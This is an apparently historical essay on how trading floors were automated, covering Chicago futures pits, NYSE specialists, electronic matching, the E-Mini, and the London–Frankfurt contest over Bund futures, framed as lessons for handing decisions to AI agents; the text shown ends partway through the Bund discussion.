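# What the automation of trading floors teaches about handing judgment to AI

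## How a trading floor worked and what machines took over

A financial exchange is a market whose members buy and sell shares, bonds, commodities or contracts based on them, under common rules. For most of their history, exchanges used open outcry, in which people gathered on a floor and traded by voice and hand signal. On a futures exchange, they stood in a tiered ring called the pit. Between the 1970s and the 2010s, computers took over nearly all of this work. They first carried orders to the floor, then matched buyers with sellers, and eventually chose many of the trades. In January 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, described how trading had moved from people shouting on floors to advanced computers, and from speeds measured in seconds to microseconds, or millionths of a second (SEC 2010).

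After trading was automated, ordinary trades got cheaper, new kinds of sudden failure appeared, and regulators responded with halts, limits and liability. This history is relevant to AI because firms are now handing similar decisions to learned systems, and people in trading handed such decisions to machines early, on a large scale, and with time-stamped records of what went wrong. The comparison is limited because nearly all the machines in the older cases followed rules written by programmers, and modern AI systems don't work that way.

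### One order through a futures pit

A futures contract is a standardised agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a set future date. Suppose that in 1989 a pension fund manager holds US Treasury bonds and worries that interest rates will rise, which would push bond prices down. The manager can sell Treasury bond futures at the Chicago Board of Trade, so that a gain on the futures would offset a loss on the bonds. The manager phones a booth at the edge of the trading floor and asks to sell ten contracts, each covering $100,000 of bonds.

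A clerk in the booth takes the order and either sends it to the pit on paper with a runner or signals it across the room by hand. The fund's broker, standing in the crowd, shouts the offer and holds up a hand with the palm facing out, the sign for selling. When someone accepts, the broker signals the price back to the booth and the clerk repeats it to the customer, who is usually still on the line. The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of the US Congress, put the whole process at about three seconds in *The Operation of Futures Markets* (1990). *The Money Pit* (1989), in the magazine Savvy, gives a looser figure of under a minute, perhaps because it counts orders that a runner carried. Afterwards a clearing organisation becomes the seller to the buyer and the buyer to the seller, and guarantees the trade.

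The person who accepted was as likely to be a "local", a member trading with their own money, as another broker with a customer. Barbara Schweppe, a local in Chicago, explained the trade to Savvy using a pencil as her example: you buy it for ten cents, sell it for fifteen, never hold it, and pocket the nickel. The nickel is the spread, the gap between the best price on offer to buyers and the best price on offer to sellers. For everyone else it is a cost of trading. A market maker is a person or program that continually quotes prices at which it will buy and sell, and it earns the spread for standing ready. In return, customers get liquidity, meaning how much they can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much.

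Much of the skill was physical. Kevin Grady, a former New York floor trader, told Morrison (2015) that he could recognise by voice who was bidding from across the pit. This reliance on personal traits also made the pit unfair. According to *The Operation of Futures Markets*, a customer might miss the best price because the broker had a weaker voice, was short, or was unpopular. Customers could hardly check, since off the floor they knew at most the last traded price and perhaps a recent bid and offer (Gorham, 2011, *The long, promising evolution of screen-based trading*). People also made mistakes. Karen Doherty, a Chicago broker, once bought 50 contracts on a clerk's word, then learned that the customer had wanted 5. The error cost $10,000 in less than a minute.

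Locals could stop quoting whenever they liked, because no rule required them to keep prices steady. Staff at the futures regulator instead credited daily price limits and caps on the size of speculators' positions with keeping futures markets stable.

### One order through a specialist

The New York Stock Exchange instead gave each stock a single official market maker, the specialist, who stood at a fixed post on the floor. *The Operation of Stock Markets* (1990), from the same congressional office, traces a typical order. Say a customer wants to buy 3,000 shares. That is too many for SuperDOT, the electronic system that by the late 1980s sent orders of up to about 2,000 shares straight to the specialist's post. The order goes by wire to the brokerage firm's booth, where a clerk writes a floor ticket, and a floor broker walks it to the post.

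There the broker can buy from another broker standing at the post, from a customer who earlier left a limit order (an instruction to trade only at a stated price or better), or from the specialist's own shares. The specialist kept the waiting limit orders in a "book", at first a looseleaf notebook and later a screen, and with some exceptions did not have to show it to anyone.

The specialist had a legal privilege and two duties that came with it. Specialists had to quote a price and trade for their own account when nobody else was bidding or offering near the market price. They also had to stand aside when customers were already willing to trade there. In a 1985 study of the system, Hans Stoll estimated that specialists might take part in more than 70% of the exchange's trades, as brokers or as dealers.

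### The same order in an electronic book

On an electronic exchange, the order for 3,000 shares goes to the matching engine, a computer that pairs orders by fixed rules. The order book lists all waiting orders with their prices and quantities. Here is a small invented order book at 10:02 a.m.

| Side | Trader | Price | Shares | Time entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | D | $20.05 | 4,000 | 9:59 |
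| Sell | C | $20.03 | 2,000 | 9:58 |
| Sell | B | $20.02 | 1,500 | 10:01 |
| Sell | A | $20.02 | 1,000 | 10:00 |
| Buy | E | $20.00 | 1,200 | 10:00 |
| Buy | F | $19.99 | 2,500 | 9:57 |

The best offer is $20.02 and the best bid is $20.00, so the spread is two cents. Under the usual rule, called price-time priority, the engine takes the best price first, and among orders at the same price it takes the earliest. C has waited longest of the sellers but asks a cent more than A and B, so C comes after both. A comes before B because A's order arrived a minute earlier.

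The customer sends a market order, an instruction to trade at once at whatever price is available. The engine buys 1,000 shares from A and 1,500 from B at $20.02, then 500 from C at $20.03, regardless of any trader's voice, height or popularity. The customer pays $60,065, or just under $20.022 a share.

Suppose instead that B, C and D cancel a moment before the order arrives. That leaves A's 1,000 shares, followed by 500 at $20.10, 500 at $20.60 and 1,000 at $23.00. The engine applies the same rule and works its way up the list. The customer pays $63,370, an average of about $21.12 a share, and the last trade is at $23.00, almost 15% above the first. Nothing has malfunctioned, and no news has come out about the company. A market order has no price limit, whereas a limit order at $20.10 would have bought 1,500 shares and left the rest waiting in the book.

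A specialist who saw that gap had a duty to fill it. Nobody wrote such a duty into the matching engine, which holds no shares and only pairs the orders others send. Exchanges later restored some of the protection with circuit breakers, separate rules that pause trading when prices move by more than a set amount.

### Four tasks, handed over at different times

The people on the floor did four jobs at once: pairing orders, quoting prices, working large orders and deciding what to trade. Machines took over these jobs at different times, so it helps to consider them separately.

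Pairing orders was the first task machines took over, though even this took decades. Instinet, a network founded in 1969, let banks, insurers and mutual funds trade shares with each other anonymously and without a broker, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. NASDAQ, which opened in 1971, put dealers' quotes on a screen, but as late as 1990 *The Operation of Stock Markets* still described it as basically a telephone market, with automatic execution for small orders. Instinet's own timeline therefore overstates the change when it calls NASDAQ the first fully electronic stock market. The New York Stock Exchange's bond system of 1977 went a little further and suggested matches, which became binding only after brokers approved a printout. Fully electronic futures exchanges followed from 1984. Gorham credits the first successful one to New Zealand wool traders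 who could not agree on which city should have the floor.

Machines took over quoting prices later, mostly in the 2000s. NASDAQ's 1971 screens displayed prices that human dealers had chosen, whereas the newer programs set the quotes themselves and revise them many times a second. Much of this is high-frequency trading, in which automated systems make very large numbers of fast, small trades and hold positions briefly. That is a working definition, and the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes that the term has no precise legal one. Estimates of its size are therefore rough. At an SEC roundtable in June 2010, a speaker said that some put it at half or more of total trading volume. Some of these firms are market makers and earn the spread, like Schweppe's nickel.

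A fund that wants to buy a million shares has to hide the size of its order, because if others learn of it, the price will rise before the fund can finish buying. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) recounts that floor brokers dealt with this by trading in small pieces and never revealing the total. An execution algorithm automates this by splitting a large "parent" order into small "child" orders and sending them to market over time. By 2010 this was routine for big investors, and much of the hidden trading in New York shares had apparently moved off the floor to other venues.

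People have handed over the choice of what to trade less completely than any other task. Some funds were selling by formula in the 1980s, and high-frequency firms let programs pick individual trades within limits that people set. But a pension fund's trustees still choose how much to hold in bonds. The newest step is AI trading agents, programs that use a learned model to choose trades themselves.

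Every case from the Chicago pits to the AI agents of 2026 involves at least one of these tasks. The fights over the floors in Chicago, London and New York were mainly about pairing orders and quoting prices. The 1987 crash raised the problem of deciding by rule, and the May 2010 crash raised the problem of working a large order while other programs withdrew their quotes.

### Rules, learned models and agents

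The kind of machine that does the task also matters. A fixed rule is an instruction a person wrote in advance, such as "sell 100 contracts if the index falls 3%". Anyone who has the code can work out what the rule will do in a given case, but not necessarily what will happen when a thousand such rules operate in one market.

A learned model gets its behaviour from data. Training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs, such as forecasts of the next minute's price, fit past examples. Its builders can test the model, but they usually cannot tell from those numbers why it will buy or sell.

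A language-model agent is a program built on a model trained on large amounts of text. It takes in instructions, news and prices and acts through tools such as an order-entry system. No programmer writes out its trading rule, and rewording its instructions can change what it trades.

### When one loss becomes everyone's

Somebody lost money on Doherty's 50 contracts, but trading in the pit continued. A much bigger error can bankrupt a firm while the market keeps working. Systemic fragility, by contrast, is the tendency of a system to fail as a whole after a shock that each of its parts could survive alone.

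In the invented order book, B, C and D each had good reason to cancel if, for example, all three ran similar software that registered the same warning sign. By protecting themselves at the same time, they emptied the book. These are correlated decisions, choices that many actors make alike because they share a rule, a model or a source of information. If the resulting jump in price sets off more orders in the same direction, those orders can move the price further, which is called positive feedback. It usually takes the form of a price fall that causes sales, which cause a further fall.

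The SEC raised much the same worry in its 2010 release, a few months before the flash crash. It wrote that many trading firms might be following similar strategies, and that if those strategies lost money together, the firms could get into distress at the same time, make prices swing and pass losses on to their lenders. But it also noted that the automated share markets had kept operating smoothly in the autumn of 2008, when volume and volatility were at record highs, which is the best evidence that automation alone does not make a market fragile.

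### From the first screens to the closing of the pits

Pardo-Guerra (2019) writes in *Markets in Milliseconds*, the opening chapter of a history of stock market automation, that automation "just sort of happened", through years of tinkering by engineers whom hardly anyone noticed. No single invention or date marks the change, and the dates below are the steps that outsiders could see.

- 1969: Instinet begins trading between institutions without brokers.
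- 1971: NASDAQ puts dealers' quotes on screens.
- 1977: The New York Stock Exchange starts its Automated Bond System.
- 1984: SuperDOT starts sending small orders electronically to New York specialists. In October INTEX, the first electronic futures exchange, opens in Bermuda, trades 142 gold contracts on its first day, and never recovers.
- 1985: The New Zealand Futures Exchange opens on screens and survives.
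- 1987–89: Within 18 months of the October 1987 crash, the whole New York floor moves to electronic order books, by the SEC Historical Society's account.
- 1990: An all-electronic German exchange, the Deutsche Terminbörse, opens.
- 1992: Globex, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic system, goes live.
- 1998: The German exchange completes its capture of trading in German government bond futures from London's floor.
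- 2015: In July CME Group (2015), by then the owner of both big Chicago futures exchanges, closes most of its futures pits, with open outcry down to 1% of its futures volume. The S&P 500 futures pit and most options pits stay open.

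## Chicago: the argument for keeping the pits

Leo Melamed joined the Chicago Mercantile Exchange as a runner in 1953 and was its chairman when he wrote *The Mechanics of a Commodity Futures Exchange* (1977), a law review article. In it, he argued that futures markets could succeed only with open outcry, because a market needs a continuous flow of bids and offers, and so far only traders facing each other in a pit had produced one.

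### What the floor supplied

Melamed had two main reasons for doubting that a screen could do the same. Parikh and Lohse still found both persuasive eighteen years later, in *Electronic futures markets versus floor trading* (1995). One was that the locals would buy from a customer when no other customer wanted to, and could also move to a newly listed contract and keep it trading until customers arrived.

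Pit traders had to quote a buying and a selling price together and change both at once, which they could do with a shout and a wave. The average trader in the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's pits made 60 trades an hour. On the exchange's first electronic system, an order took five to ten seconds to enter, and traders who changed an order's price lost their place in the queue.

Melamed called the other reason "pit psychology" and illustrated it with an example. A big trader, A, bought earlier in the day, and the price has been falling for half an hour. A walks into the pit, and the other traders react before A makes a bid or an offer. B, who has bet on a fall, expects A to buy again and push the price up, so B buys back some contracts to lock in a profit. C, who has bet on a rise and is losing money, fears that A has come to sell everything, so C sells at once. D, a small trader who resells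 within seconds, guesses that A will buy and tries to buy one or two contracts first. E, who holds half of a two-part position, hurries to complete it. A may then look around and leave. Melamed thought this didn't matter, because the others had already traded and would have to close their new positions later, probably the same day. He concluded that a computer could not reproduce this behavior.

Melamed concluded more from the story than it proves. It shows extra trading, which is not the same as liquidity. When C sells to whoever is bidding, C uses up bids that a customer might have wanted. The story is more convincing as an example of four people who saw the same event but did not all rush the same way, because they held different positions and drew different conclusions. Four programs with the same rule and similar positions would all have bought or all have sold.

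Brokers and locals on the floor also traded favours. *Mechanizing the Merc* (MacKenzie, 2015), a history that draws on interviews with 33 people in Chicago, describes how brokers brought locals profitable orders and sometimes asked for help in return. A broker who shouted "ten at five, I need these" wanted someone to take ten contracts at a price ending in five. A local might oblige even if the trade looked poor, since the two would stand in the same pit the next day. Traders can't make that kind of bargain on an anonymous screen. These favours are probably the best argument for the pit, because they explain why someone might supply liquidity when it doesn't pay at that moment.

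Locals also watched for anyone about to panic, and for a broker known to act for a big customer to arrive on the top step. They could get the business only if they were seen. On busy days up to 2,000 people, many of them very tall, crowded into the Merc's largest pit. In the late 1990s the Merc limited heel height after traders in platform shoes lost their balance and got hurt.

### The case for a machine

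People had proposed automating exchanges well before 1977. Mondo Visione's *Déjà vu all over again* (2006) describes a 1960s recommendation that the New York Stock Exchange commit to developing automated trading. In 1971 the economist Fischer Black published *Toward a Fully Automated Stock Exchange*, which argued that a network of computers could serve as the exchange and cut the cost of trading sharply without making prices less stable.

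In 1976 Junius Peake and two colleagues sent the SEC a design for an exchange with screens instead of a floor, anonymous orders, price-time priority and equal access from anywhere. It had nearly everything a modern exchange has. According to *Countdown to Liftoff* (Melamed, 2009), securities firms replied that it would not work and that it "would destroy the finest capital market mechanism in the world". Both objections could be true only if the SEC forced everyone to use the new system. In 1979, after lobbying by the New York Stock Exchange and its market makers, the SEC backed away from the design.

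Burns (1982), in *Electronic Trading in Futures Markets*, predicted, contrary to Melamed, that electronic trading would make futures markets more liquid. In the pit, only the broker who held a customer's limit order knew about it, whereas a screen would show it to everyone. Better information and lower costs would attract more traders, which would increase liquidity.

Burns also noted that most exchanges recorded only the half-hour in which a trade took place, so a customer could not show afterwards that a broker had served someone else first or missed a better price.

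### What the pits hid

In theory, the pit was what Markham (1991), in *The Commodity Exchange Monopoly*, called "the essence of competition", because brokers had to expose every order to rival traders. But some brokers formed groups that pooled their fees, and other traders strongly suspected them of steering profitable orders to fellow members. The rules made this possible by allowing dual trading, in which a broker fills customers' orders and also trades for their own account.

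MacKenzie recounts that four FBI agents went undercover in the late 1980s, two at the Merc and two at the Chicago Board of Trade, and secretly taped conversations. In August 1989 prosecutors obtained indictments against 45 traders and a clerk. Those traders were well under one per cent of the about 7,400 futures traders then working in Chicago, so the case does not show that the typical trader cheated.

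Grundfest, an SEC commissioner who generally defended futures trading, complained in his speech *Integrity and Competition in Chicago's Futures Markets* (1989) that the exchanges had begun to change only under extraordinary outside pressure and after much denial. In September 1989, the House of Representatives had voted 420 to 0 for a bill that would ban dual trading in busy contracts and require exchanges to time each trade to within a minute. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in *Futures Market* (1989) that automation could help detect abuses but would introduce new risks.

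### Melamed changes his mind

By then Melamed had switched to supporting electronic trading. By his own account, he changed his mind in January 1986 while watching runners rush orders to the S&P 500 pit. He had just finished a science-fiction novel about a computer that ran five planets, and it occurred to him that a real computer could surely carry orders to a screen. He told this story more than twenty years later. There was also a plainer commercial reason. Markets in Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore were growing, but their traders worked while Chicago slept. An electronic system could trade all night and take orders that might otherwise go to London, where the futures pits opened before the Asian business day ended.

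The Merc's board approved the plan, a joint venture with the news and data company Reuters, on 28 August 1987. Melamed named it Post Market Trade to reassure the floor. The members approved it in October on the condition that a pit's products would never trade on screen while that pit was open. Even this limited plan alarmed the chairman of the neighbouring Board of Trade, who compared it to the hydrogen bomb. His exchange answered Asian competition by opening its pits in the evening.

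The system, renamed Globex, opened in 1992 and ran from six in the evening to six in the morning. Parikh and Lohse put its volume at 6,000 contracts a day, compared with more than 550,000 in the Merc's pits. Reuters had spent about $100 million on it in return for $1 a trade. Even if Reuters received $1 for every contract, 6,000 contracts a day would earn it only about $1.5 million a year. A banker who had Globex terminals installed in his dealing rooms told MacKenzie that they mostly went unused.

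Parikh and Lohse blamed the screen's weak start partly on its hours but much more on the lack of human contact. Later events suggest that the hours mattered more. The members had allowed the screen to operate only when most of its natural customers had gone home, so its weak start was poor evidence about screens in general. Exchanges with no floor to protect were doing better. By Gorham's count, eight of the first ten screen-based derivatives exchanges took hold, and OM, a Swedish options exchange that opened in 1985, was trading 30,000 contracts a day within two years.

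### A pit drawn on a screen

The Board of Trade had meanwhile tried to automate without giving up the pit's social life. In early 1989 it announced Aurora, a system it was developing with Apple and two other technology companies. The screen would show a picture of a pit, with an icon for each trader who was quoting the best price. Traders would click on the person they wanted to deal with. As on the physical floor, they could be in only one pit at a time.

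On Globex a trader saw only anonymous prices and quantities, and the first order at the best price traded first. This design was deliberate, because Melamed was fighting the broker groups and did not want to recreate them in software. One of the people behind Globex told MacKenzie that the Board of Trade's side "wanted to pick their brother-in-law".

Grundfest thought the difference mattered a great deal. A trader has less reason to be the first to offer a better price if the business can still go to somebody's friend. Aurora might also have hurt the small locals it seemed designed to protect, because a big customer would rather click once on a large trader than five times on small ones. Two people who had arranged an illegal deal by telephone could also be sure of finding each other on the screen.

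The Board of Trade cancelled Aurora because the international data links of the time were too slow to show where every icon was, not because of any of this. Chicago therefore got anonymous matching partly by accident, and MacKenzie thinks most pit traders might well have preferred something like Aurora. Parikh and Lohse were still proposing a similar design in 1995, with traders' initials moving around an electronic pit.

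### The E-Mini

Competition for a licence put the 1977 argument to the test in 1997. Both Chicago exchanges wanted to trade futures on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the Merc expected to lose. Melamed and his allies planned a smaller version of the Merc's S&P 500 future for ordinary investors. The pit contract gained or lost $500 for each point on the index, so one contract was equivalent to about $500,000 of shares. The new contract, the E-Mini, would move by $50 a point and trade on Globex during the day.

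Many people on the floor said this broke the promise of 1987. The Merc's lawyer considered a smaller contract to be a different contract. Death threats against Melamed, which had begun the year before during a fight over broker groups, started again. The Board of Trade won the Dow licence in June, and the E-Mini opened on 9 September.

A new contract is useless without traders, and Bill Shepard, one of Melamed's allies, had thought of a way to attract them. In October the Merc halved the pit contract to $250 a point, so that five E-Minis equalled one pit contract. Suppose, with invented prices, that someone in the pit is selling at 950.0 while someone on Globex is bidding 950.5. A trader can buy one contract in the pit, sell five E-Minis on Globex, and keep half a point, or $125 before costs, whatever the index does next. This is arbitrage, profiting from a price difference between two versions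 of the same thing.

The Merc built a tiered stand above the S&P pit with more than a hundred Globex terminals. Traders worked in pairs, one at a screen and the other in the pit below, communicating by hand signal or headset. Whenever the Globex and pit prices drifted apart, traders brought them back together by trading the difference. A small investor with access only to Globex therefore got close to the pit's price. Volume grew quickly, and the E-Mini soon began to overtake the pit contract. Thirteen years later, the flash crash of May 2010 began in the E-Mini.

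The price gaps closed so fast that traders at the terminals began to compete on speed. At least two firms reprogrammed computer-game joysticks to send orders faster than a keyboard could. Then some firms wrote programs that read the data meant for the terminal's display and sent back imitation keystrokes. The Merc had not designed Globex for this. In every early automation project MacKenzie knows of, the designers assumed a person would type in the orders. The members had argued for ten years about letting a computer pair orders, and within a few years of the E-Mini's launch computers were also quoting the prices.

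Fear of European competitors pushed the Merc further toward electronic trading. After London's pits lost trading in German government bond futures to an electronic rival, the Merc's members voted in January 1999 to let everything trade at any hour on Globex, its electronic system. In the Eurodollar pit, which dealt in futures on dollar interest rates, almost everyone kept trading face to face. Then in 2004 London's exchange, which had by then become electronic, announced a competing Eurodollar contract. The Merc's leaders threatened to close the pit unless at least a quarter of its trading moved to Globex. Once the move began, it went faster than they had expected. One trader told MacKenzie that his partner still spent his days on the steps of the nearly deserted pit.

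### What the sceptics got right

A screen could support a liquid futures market without faces or voices, so the central claim for keeping the pits was wrong. Melamed wrote that he had been "sadly mistaken". When most of Chicago's futures pits closed in 2015, little trading was left in them.

But the E-Mini drew its liquidity from the pit, through people who could trade in both and arbitraged between them. Two of the automated firms that grew out of this arbitrage, Getco and Jump Trading, had founders from Chicago's trading floors, and such firms turned the locals' standard strategies into code. The locals' work did matter, as Melamed had said in 1977, but nobody had to do it in person. Individual traders often lost a good deal more, because those who relied on the pit's noise and the looks on other traders' faces could not use that skill on a screen.

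Some of the pit's customs also had uses that were easy to miss, and the first electronic version left out an unwritten rule that the market turned out to need. Eurodollar prices could stay still for hours, and brokers in Chicago's pits commonly shared a big order among everyone quoting the same price. Globex at first filled orders strictly first come, first served, so a trader could enter an enormous order, sit at the front of the queue all day and leave almost nothing for anyone behind. About a year into the changeover, the Merc switched to sharing in proportion to size. If A is bidding for 40 contracts and B for 20 at the same price, and a seller offers 30, A gets 20 and B gets 10, regardless of who bid first. The exchange later added the pit's habit of first rewarding whoever had improved the price. MacKenzie could not establish whether the switch to proportional sharing was meant to copy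 the floor or just to fix a problem.

An exchange that keeps its pit also has a backup if electronic trading fails. WatersTechnology's *Ghost in the Machine?* describes a technical fault that halted Globex trading in Eurodollar futures while open outcry continued.

Other resistance was mostly a defence of income. Brokers made their living from customers who had to pay someone to carry their orders into the pit. When regulators wanted traders to record their deals in pen instead of pencil, the Merc had to negotiate with the traders for eight months before they agreed. In 1982 Melamed told Peake, who was preparing the electronic exchange INTEX, that he "did not have a ghost of a chance". The Chicago exchanges then hurt its chances. According to Gorham, they suggested to brokerage firms that any firm sending trades to INTEX could lose its best booths on the floor.

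The promise of 1987 is harder to classify. If customers really preferred the pit, there was no need to ban the screen from competing with it. But splitting orders between the two can leave both with less liquidity, so a trader who honestly believed in the pit had some reason to vote for the ban.

### Telling knowledge from interest in 1977

An outsider in 1977 could not have judged the argument for keeping the pits by asking who stood to lose. Most of the people who understood a futures pit made their living in one, so ignoring them would have meant ignoring most of what was known about pits. WatersTechnology's *New School Conference Panel Concerned About Electronic Trading* reports that a panel of brokers and traders who worked off the floor also questioned whether systems like Globex were viable or worth the cost.

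The advocates of automation had interests as well. Peake went on to run INTEX. Thomas Peterffy had built his fortune on electronic trading. In *Why Some Dealers and Exchanges Have Been Slow to Automate*, he and Battan accused some floor dealers in shares and options of improperly exploiting their advantages of time and place.

Melamed's claim had two parts that would have been better judged separately. The first was that no computer then available could do what the locals did. He was well placed to judge that, and he was right. The second was that no computer ever could, but decades in the pits gave him no special knowledge of what computers would become.

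The outsider could also have asked how wide the spread was, how many contracts a customer could sell before the price moved, and how much of that capacity the locals supplied. Those figures could later have been compared with a screen's. The exchanges recorded trades only by the half-hour, so they could hardly have answered well. But it would have been informative to learn whether they wanted to keep better records, since people who believe their floor gives customers good prices should want to be able to prove it.

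The best evidence would have come from trading one contract on a floor and a screen during the same hours, with no penalty for firms that used the screen. Traders go where other traders already are, so a new market in an established contract will usually fail even if its system is better. INTEX's collapse and Globex's light overnight trading therefore didn't show much about which system was better. The Merc came close to a fair trial only with the E-Mini, twenty years after Melamed's article, and it did so because it feared the Board of Trade.

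## London and Frankfurt: the contest over Bund futures

From November 1990 until 1998, traders could deal in futures on the Bund, the ten-year German government bond, either in a pit in London or on a screen in Frankfurt for most of the same working day. Both exchanges' contracts covered DM 250,000 of bonds and differed only in details such as the last trading day, so pit and screen trading could be compared directly. Chicago's members had ruled out that comparison by keeping Globex closed during pit hours.

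The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) opened in 1982 with pits modelled on Chicago's, and launched its Bund future in 1988. Seventeen German banks founded the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) in Frankfurt in 1990. It had no trading floor and listed its own Bund future that November.

The contest wasn't a clean experiment, because London had a two-year lead and a wider range of other contracts, while DTB's owners were also among its biggest customers. After disappointing early volume, leading German banks made a gentlemen's agreement in July 1991 to act as market makers for the Bund on DTB, and in November they committed to volume targets (Cantillon and Yin, 2010, *Competition between Exchanges*). DTB's early growth is therefore weak evidence of what traders without a stake in it preferred.

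### Eight years of market share

Bessler and Book (2002), in *Elektronischer Handel versus Präsenzhandel*, give the number of contracts traded each year, from which the shares below follow.

| Year | London (millions) | Frankfurt (millions) | London's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 10.1 | 2.3 | 81% |
| 1992 | 13.6 | 5.3 | 72% |
| 1993 | 20.4 | 7.6 | 73% |
| 1994 | 37.3 | 14.2 | 72% |
| 1995 | 32.2 | 12.5 | 72% |
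| 1996 | 39.8 | 16.5 | 71% |
| 1997 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 59% |
| 1998 | 14.5 | 89.9 | 14% |

For almost five years Frankfurt's monthly share of Bund futures trading stayed between 25% and 30%. It rose above that range in October 1996 and kept rising. In May 1998 The Independent's *Liffe faces loss of trade* reported that London's share had dropped from 75% to 19% in less than a year. The 19% is right for April, but 75% is probably too high for 1997. Pirrong (2005), in *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*, puts London's share at about 65% at the start of 1997. London then lost about one percentage point a month until December, and about eight points a month from January to July 1998. By October Frankfurt had more than 99.9% of the trading.

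When the June contract expired on Friday 5 June 1998, traders in the London pit held a minute's silence. "The bund is gone," said the head of one futures firm (Callaway 1998, *Futures traders silenced by German rival*).

### What economists could measure before the end

Several economists compared the two markets while London still had most of the business, and their results contradicted each other. Pirrong (1996), in *Market liquidity and depth on computerized and open outcry trading systems*, used the prices of completed trades at 15-minute intervals from July 1992 to June 1993. He found somewhat wider spreads in London, though he could reject the hypothesis of equal spreads in only four of twelve cases. He also compared depth by measuring how much more prices moved when past trading predicted high volume, since even a predictable rush of orders should swing prices in a shallow market.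 These expected increases in volume moved prices less in Frankfurt, which suggested that its screen-based market was deeper.

Shyy and Lee looked at quoted prices on six days in November 1993 and found wider spreads in Frankfurt. Kofman and Moser, using data from spring 1992, found no difference. Breedon and Holland tried to explain the disagreement in a 1997 Bank of England working paper, *Electronic versus open outcry markets*. They collected every trade and minute-by-minute quotes from both exchanges between 10 April and 2 June 1995, then calculated the spread in several ways.

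A hypothetical example shows why the choice of method matters. Suppose the best bid is 93.65 and the best offer is 93.66. As customers sell and buy, the recorded trade prices bounce by 0.01. An economist who has only those prices can infer the spread from the bounce, but if the whole market is rising, the record mixes the bounce with the rise. Quotes avoid this problem, but they show the prices traders offered, not the prices customers paid. If the offer moves and a customer pays 93.67, the spread in the last recorded quote is still 0.01, but the effective spread, which is twice the distance between the price paid and the midpoint of that quote, is 0.03.

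| Measure (per cent) | Data used | London | Frankfurt | London relative to Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (size of the bounce) | Trades | 0.00636 | 0.00478 | 33% wider |
| Thompson-Waller (average price change) | Trades | 0.01722 | 0.01492 | 15% wider |
| Effective spread | Both | 0.01472 | 0.01406 | 5% wider |
| Quoted spread | Quotes | 0.01044 | 0.01322 | 21% narrower |

Either exchange can therefore appear to have had the narrower spread on the same trading days, depending on the data used. In London, observers recorded quotes from the pit, where a shouted price was good only for as long as "the breath is warm", so a recorded quote could easily fail to match the next trade. Breedon and Holland trusted the effective spread most, and on that measure the exchanges differed by less than DM 2 on a contract covering DM 250,000 of bonds.

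This comparison of spreads does not adjust for trade size, because London's intraday records of size were unreliable. The average trade was 53 contracts in London and 20 in Frankfurt. Large orders usually cost more per contract to fill, so London may have been no more expensive for trades of the same size, despite its slightly wider spread. Frankfurt contributed at least as much to price discovery as its share of trading would suggest. It had little more than a quarter of the volume, yet price changes in each market predicted changes in the other.

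A later comparison, *The liquidity of automated exchanges*, used data from a period when the two exchanges' market shares were closer. It found wider quoted spreads in London, even after controlling for other influences on spreads, so the floor had lost its earlier advantage on this measure.

The results for volatile periods were harder to interpret. London's share of trades rose when prices had moved more over the previous 15 minutes, which could mean that traders trusted the pit more under stress. But the effect was small, and effective spreads widened about equally on both exchanges. Traders may also go to the bigger market when they are nervous. Breedon and Holland cite a study of futures on Japan's Nikkei share index, which traded in both Osaka and Singapore. The bigger market there was electronic, and its share rose in volatile periods.

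The Bank of England published Breedon and Holland's paper on 30 January 1998. *Electronic Trading on Futures Exchanges* (Sarkar and Tozzi 1998), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that same month, still called open outcry "the best way to trade highly active contracts". This view had some basis, because firms trading large blocks on DTB complained that they paid more than small traders did, and locals in a pit were good at absorbing big orders. But the Bund future was among the most active contracts, and Frankfurt's volume in it overtook London's that month.

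### Why traders stayed, then left

Trading was cheaper in Frankfurt from the beginning. The regular fee there was DM 0.50 a contract, compared with about DM 1.16 in London. A firm trading on a floor also had to pay more people. One LIFFE member estimated in late 1997 that its floor operation cost £1.7 million a year, while similar trading by screen would cost £0.2 million. Despite its lower costs, Frankfurt had not held a share above 30% for long before late 1996.

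A low fee was worth little to a big trader whose order moved the price. Pirrong estimated the cost of this price movement in a 2005 study, using trading on one day a week between June 1997 and July 1998. In October 1997 an order for 100 contracts was still about $4 a contract cheaper in London, counting both price movement and fees. Exchange fees were well under a dollar a contract, so Frankfurt could not have closed that gap by discounting them.

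In November the two markets became about equally deep. In January 1998 DTB abolished several membership charges and capped each user's total trading fees, which made an extra trade effectively free for medium and large traders. Its share rose 17 percentage points that month. LIFFE did not cut its fees until 27 March. By then a 200-contract order was about $6 a contract cheaper in Frankfurt for traders who had reached the cap. Pirrong warns that the method probably overstates the differences for large trades, but the markets had become about equally deep before a small difference in fees decided where the business went.

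Economists call this tipping. Each trader who leaves makes the old market a little worse for those who remain, and each loss does more damage as volume falls. In Pirrong's data, a fall in daily volume from 200,000 contracts to 120,000 hardly changed how far a trade moved the price, but a fall from 120,000 to 40,000 changed it a great deal. London could therefore lose business for a year without much visible harm. Its spreads did not widen markedly until its share was below 20%, so anyone watching them for a warning would have got it after the contest was over. A former chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, interviewed anonymously at around that time, put the point of no return much earlier: "At 45 percent you've already lost."

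The reason Frankfurt began to gain in late 1996 is less clear. Bessler and Book attribute it to access combined with low costs. From January 1996 a European directive let investment firms authorised in one EU country join exchanges in the others. DTB opened connection points in London and Chicago that year, and US regulators let it install terminals in the US. Between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998, the number of DTB members outside Germany rose from 35 to 190, and the number in Britain rose from 3 to 66.

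Book worked for Deutsche Börse, which controlled DTB, and this explanation makes the company's strategy look good. The timing also fits poorly, because DTB had only 25 British members at the end of 1997 and gained the other 41 in 1998, when many firms were surely joining because trading was already moving there. But a few members can bring a lot of trading. By October 1997, firms with terminals in the United States accounted for 18% of DTB's Bund volume, although some of those orders might have gone to Frankfurt anyway.

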